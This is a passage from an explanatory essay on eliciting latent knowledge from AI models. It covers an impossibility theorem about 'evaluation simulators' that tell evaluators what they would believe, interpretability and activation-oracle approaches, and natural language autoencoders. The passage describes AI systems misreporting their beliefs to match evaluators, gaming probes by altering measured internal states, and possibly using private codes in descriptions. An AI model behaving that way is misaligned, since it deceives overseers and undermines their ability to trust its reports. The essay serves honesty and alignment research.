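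The post concedes that interpretability was not ready for this in 2022, and that the reporter would copy any systematic errors the experts made. The experts may also have no unique answer to give. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of consistent interpretations for one circuit in a tiny network, so a reporter trained by experts might learn only which interpretation those experts happened to choose.

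The other remedy is to track how each of the network's internal terms arose. If researchers know that the next batch of training data will introduce cats, they can watch for a new circuit that responds to cats, record what it represents and follow it through later training. To interpret a part of the network, the reporter would also receive the training data, that part's earlier states and the reporter's previous interpretations of those states.

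This applies historical theories of content to engineering, and it could help when a network's current state fits several interpretations. A state that developed while a model was only predicting guidebooks has a different history from one that developed while the model was getting travellers to the right station. But history helps only if the rival interpretations involve different histories. If the planner learned about every bridge from its inspection report, a state that arose in response to those reports could be about the bridges or about the reports.

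### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues turned ELK into a mathematical problem. In their framework, an agent is a rule that gives a policy, or way of answering questions, for every version of its environment. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in every version. They define an honest answer as the agent's best guess. If the agent observes o, the answer y to a question about Y is honest when, for every alternative ŷ,

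Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

where Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. If it gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, then "The sun is shining" is honest.

An honest agent can still be wrong. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, as long as whoever gives the reward knows which answers are true.

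The main example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check the reporter's answers against another station. A robustly capable agent would stop repeating the faulty reading and estimate the wind from its other measurements and what it knows about the usual weather.

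Sunshine is harder because no instrument records it, so the developers can reward the agent only for agreeing with their best guess. Suppose they call a day sunny if it is warm and dry, and that this is always correct in the cool country where they train the agent. They then use the agent in a hotter country, where it can tell that warm, dry days are often cloudy. On a warm, dry day that it believes is cloudy, an honest agent answers "cloudy". An agent that Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator* answers "sunny", because that is what the developers would guess. Both agents would have earned full reward on every day of training.

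They prove two results about such cases:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answers affect nothing but its reward.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

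The proof of the second result, the impossibility theorem, compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. During training, exactly the same policies are best for both, so an agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere passes every test. A strategy that does not favor one capable agent over another may therefore produce this agent, which will repeat the evaluator's mistakes in the hotter country.

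The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions make the developers' task easier, so they don't weaken the result. The most important assumption is indifference, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely failure is. Training might produce honest agents nearly every time, perhaps because they are simpler, but the developers couldn't tell this from correct answers during training.

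Rewarding the agent with the Brier score, as we paid Maria for her forecasts, wouldn't solve the problem. We can compute the score only after we find out whether it rained, and it gives her a reason to be honest only while we keep paying her. The goal of ELK is an agent that stays honest when nobody is rewarding it or checking its answers.

The theorem shows a limit on evidence, not that what the agent believes is indeterminate. It assumes that the agent has definite probabilities about sunshine, so there is always a fact about which answer would be honest. If the developers later installed a sunshine recorder, they could find out which kind of agent they had trained. If instead the agent's states fitted several interpretations equally well, there might be no single honest answer. Friedl and colleagues leave that problem aside, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable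 that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model of the world.

### Training that uses a model's internals

The theorem covers training that rewards only behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. If an honest weather reporter and an evaluation simulator compute their answers differently, developers could reward the honest computation. To do so, they would need to know which internal state is the agent's belief about sunshine, so if they are unsure what a probe detects, they are also unsure what the training rewards. The agent might also earn the reward by changing the state that the probe measures instead of changing its answer.

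Researchers have begun to train models to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) finds that such models can handle questions quite different from those in their training. They learn from questions whose answers the researchers know, such as what a hidden system prompt contained, so ELK's problem of generalising to questions with unknown answers remains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that use a secret word without revealing it, and found that training oracles on those models' activations could make the oracles unable to detect particular concepts instead of better at detecting them.

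*Natural language autoencoders* can be trained without known answers. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions contain false claims about the text given to the model being studied, and that these claims don't become less frequent with training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the training doesn't require a description to rule out other accounts of the activation.

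This is a current example of how easily statements can be made true by reinterpreting their words. If the describing model wrote "egg" for every diamond and the rebuilding model had learned the same code, they would score just as well. Both models begin as copies of the model being described and first learn from ordinary explanations written by another language model. This discourages such codes and makes the intended interpretation more likely, but the reward doesn't require it.

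A different approach avoids rewarding approval at all. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most training text into records of who claimed what. Only measurements, completed computations and proofs would enter the data as facts. "The inspector wrote that the bridge is safe" and "The bridge is safe" would then be separate statements, and the predictor would estimate the probability of the second from the first and all the other evidence.

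This is the distinction the haulage firm needs, and it removes the incentive to please an evaluator. But Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve without giving an algorithm. They also acknowledge that wording alone can't give a factual statement its intended meaning, which has to come from the wider pattern of evidence. If that evidence never separates the bridge's condition from what all the records support, the new format won't either. Friedl and colleagues hold that their results also apply to non-agentic systems of this type.

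### Which property should the model report?

A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. This is of little use to the vault's owner, since anyone can watch the video and form an opinion. It is useful only to someone who wants to know what people would believe, such as a security consultant testing how easy the guards are to fool. Stich's many truth-like properties cause little trouble here, because users such as the driver and the clerk can usually specify which one they want by asking a more exact question. The difficulty is training a model whose answer to "Is the bridge safe?" depends on the actual condition of the bridge.

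In ordinary cases, it often doesn't matter which of several reasonable interpretations the reporter uses. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. If asked whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago, the AI should say yes under any reasonable definition of "the same chair" in terms of fields. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, the AI would be wrong under any reasonable definition to say that nothing has happened to the chair.

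They also imagine people who think that flu comes from bad air, or miasma. After ten guests fall ill at a party, these people ask whether there was miasma there. If the guests had flu, "yes" may be the most helpful answer, because something real caused the pattern that these people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. We can see that these cases differ without deciding exactly what "miasma" refers to.

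For this reason, Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as failing only when the model unambiguously knows that another answer is better. One sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that reliably varies with the thing in question and, by doing so, improves the model's predictions. This is close to the causal and functional accounts of content, but Christiano and colleagues use it only to recognise clear cases, not to define knowledge.

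The choice of interpretation can still matter when a model draws distinctions that its users don't. In an example from c.trout's post, someone keeps a lump of jade in a vault in 1763, a century before anyone knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and a process in the vault turns it into nephrite. "The jade is still there" is true as the owner uses the word, but if only jadeite later turns out to have been worth protecting, the owner has suffered a serious loss that the answer didn't mention.

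The post suggests that the reporter should check whether its answer would change under different refinements of the owner's concepts. If every refinement gives the same answer, the reporter can give that answer. If not, it should warn the owner that the answer leaves out something the owner has no words for. The haulage firm could do the same for rival interpretations it already knows about, by having the planner give separate answers about the bridge, the report and what an engineer would conclude whenever these differ. This would handle most routine questions. But as a model's concepts moved further from ours, more of its answers would come with a warning, and users would have to decide whether to act on answers they couldn't fully understand.
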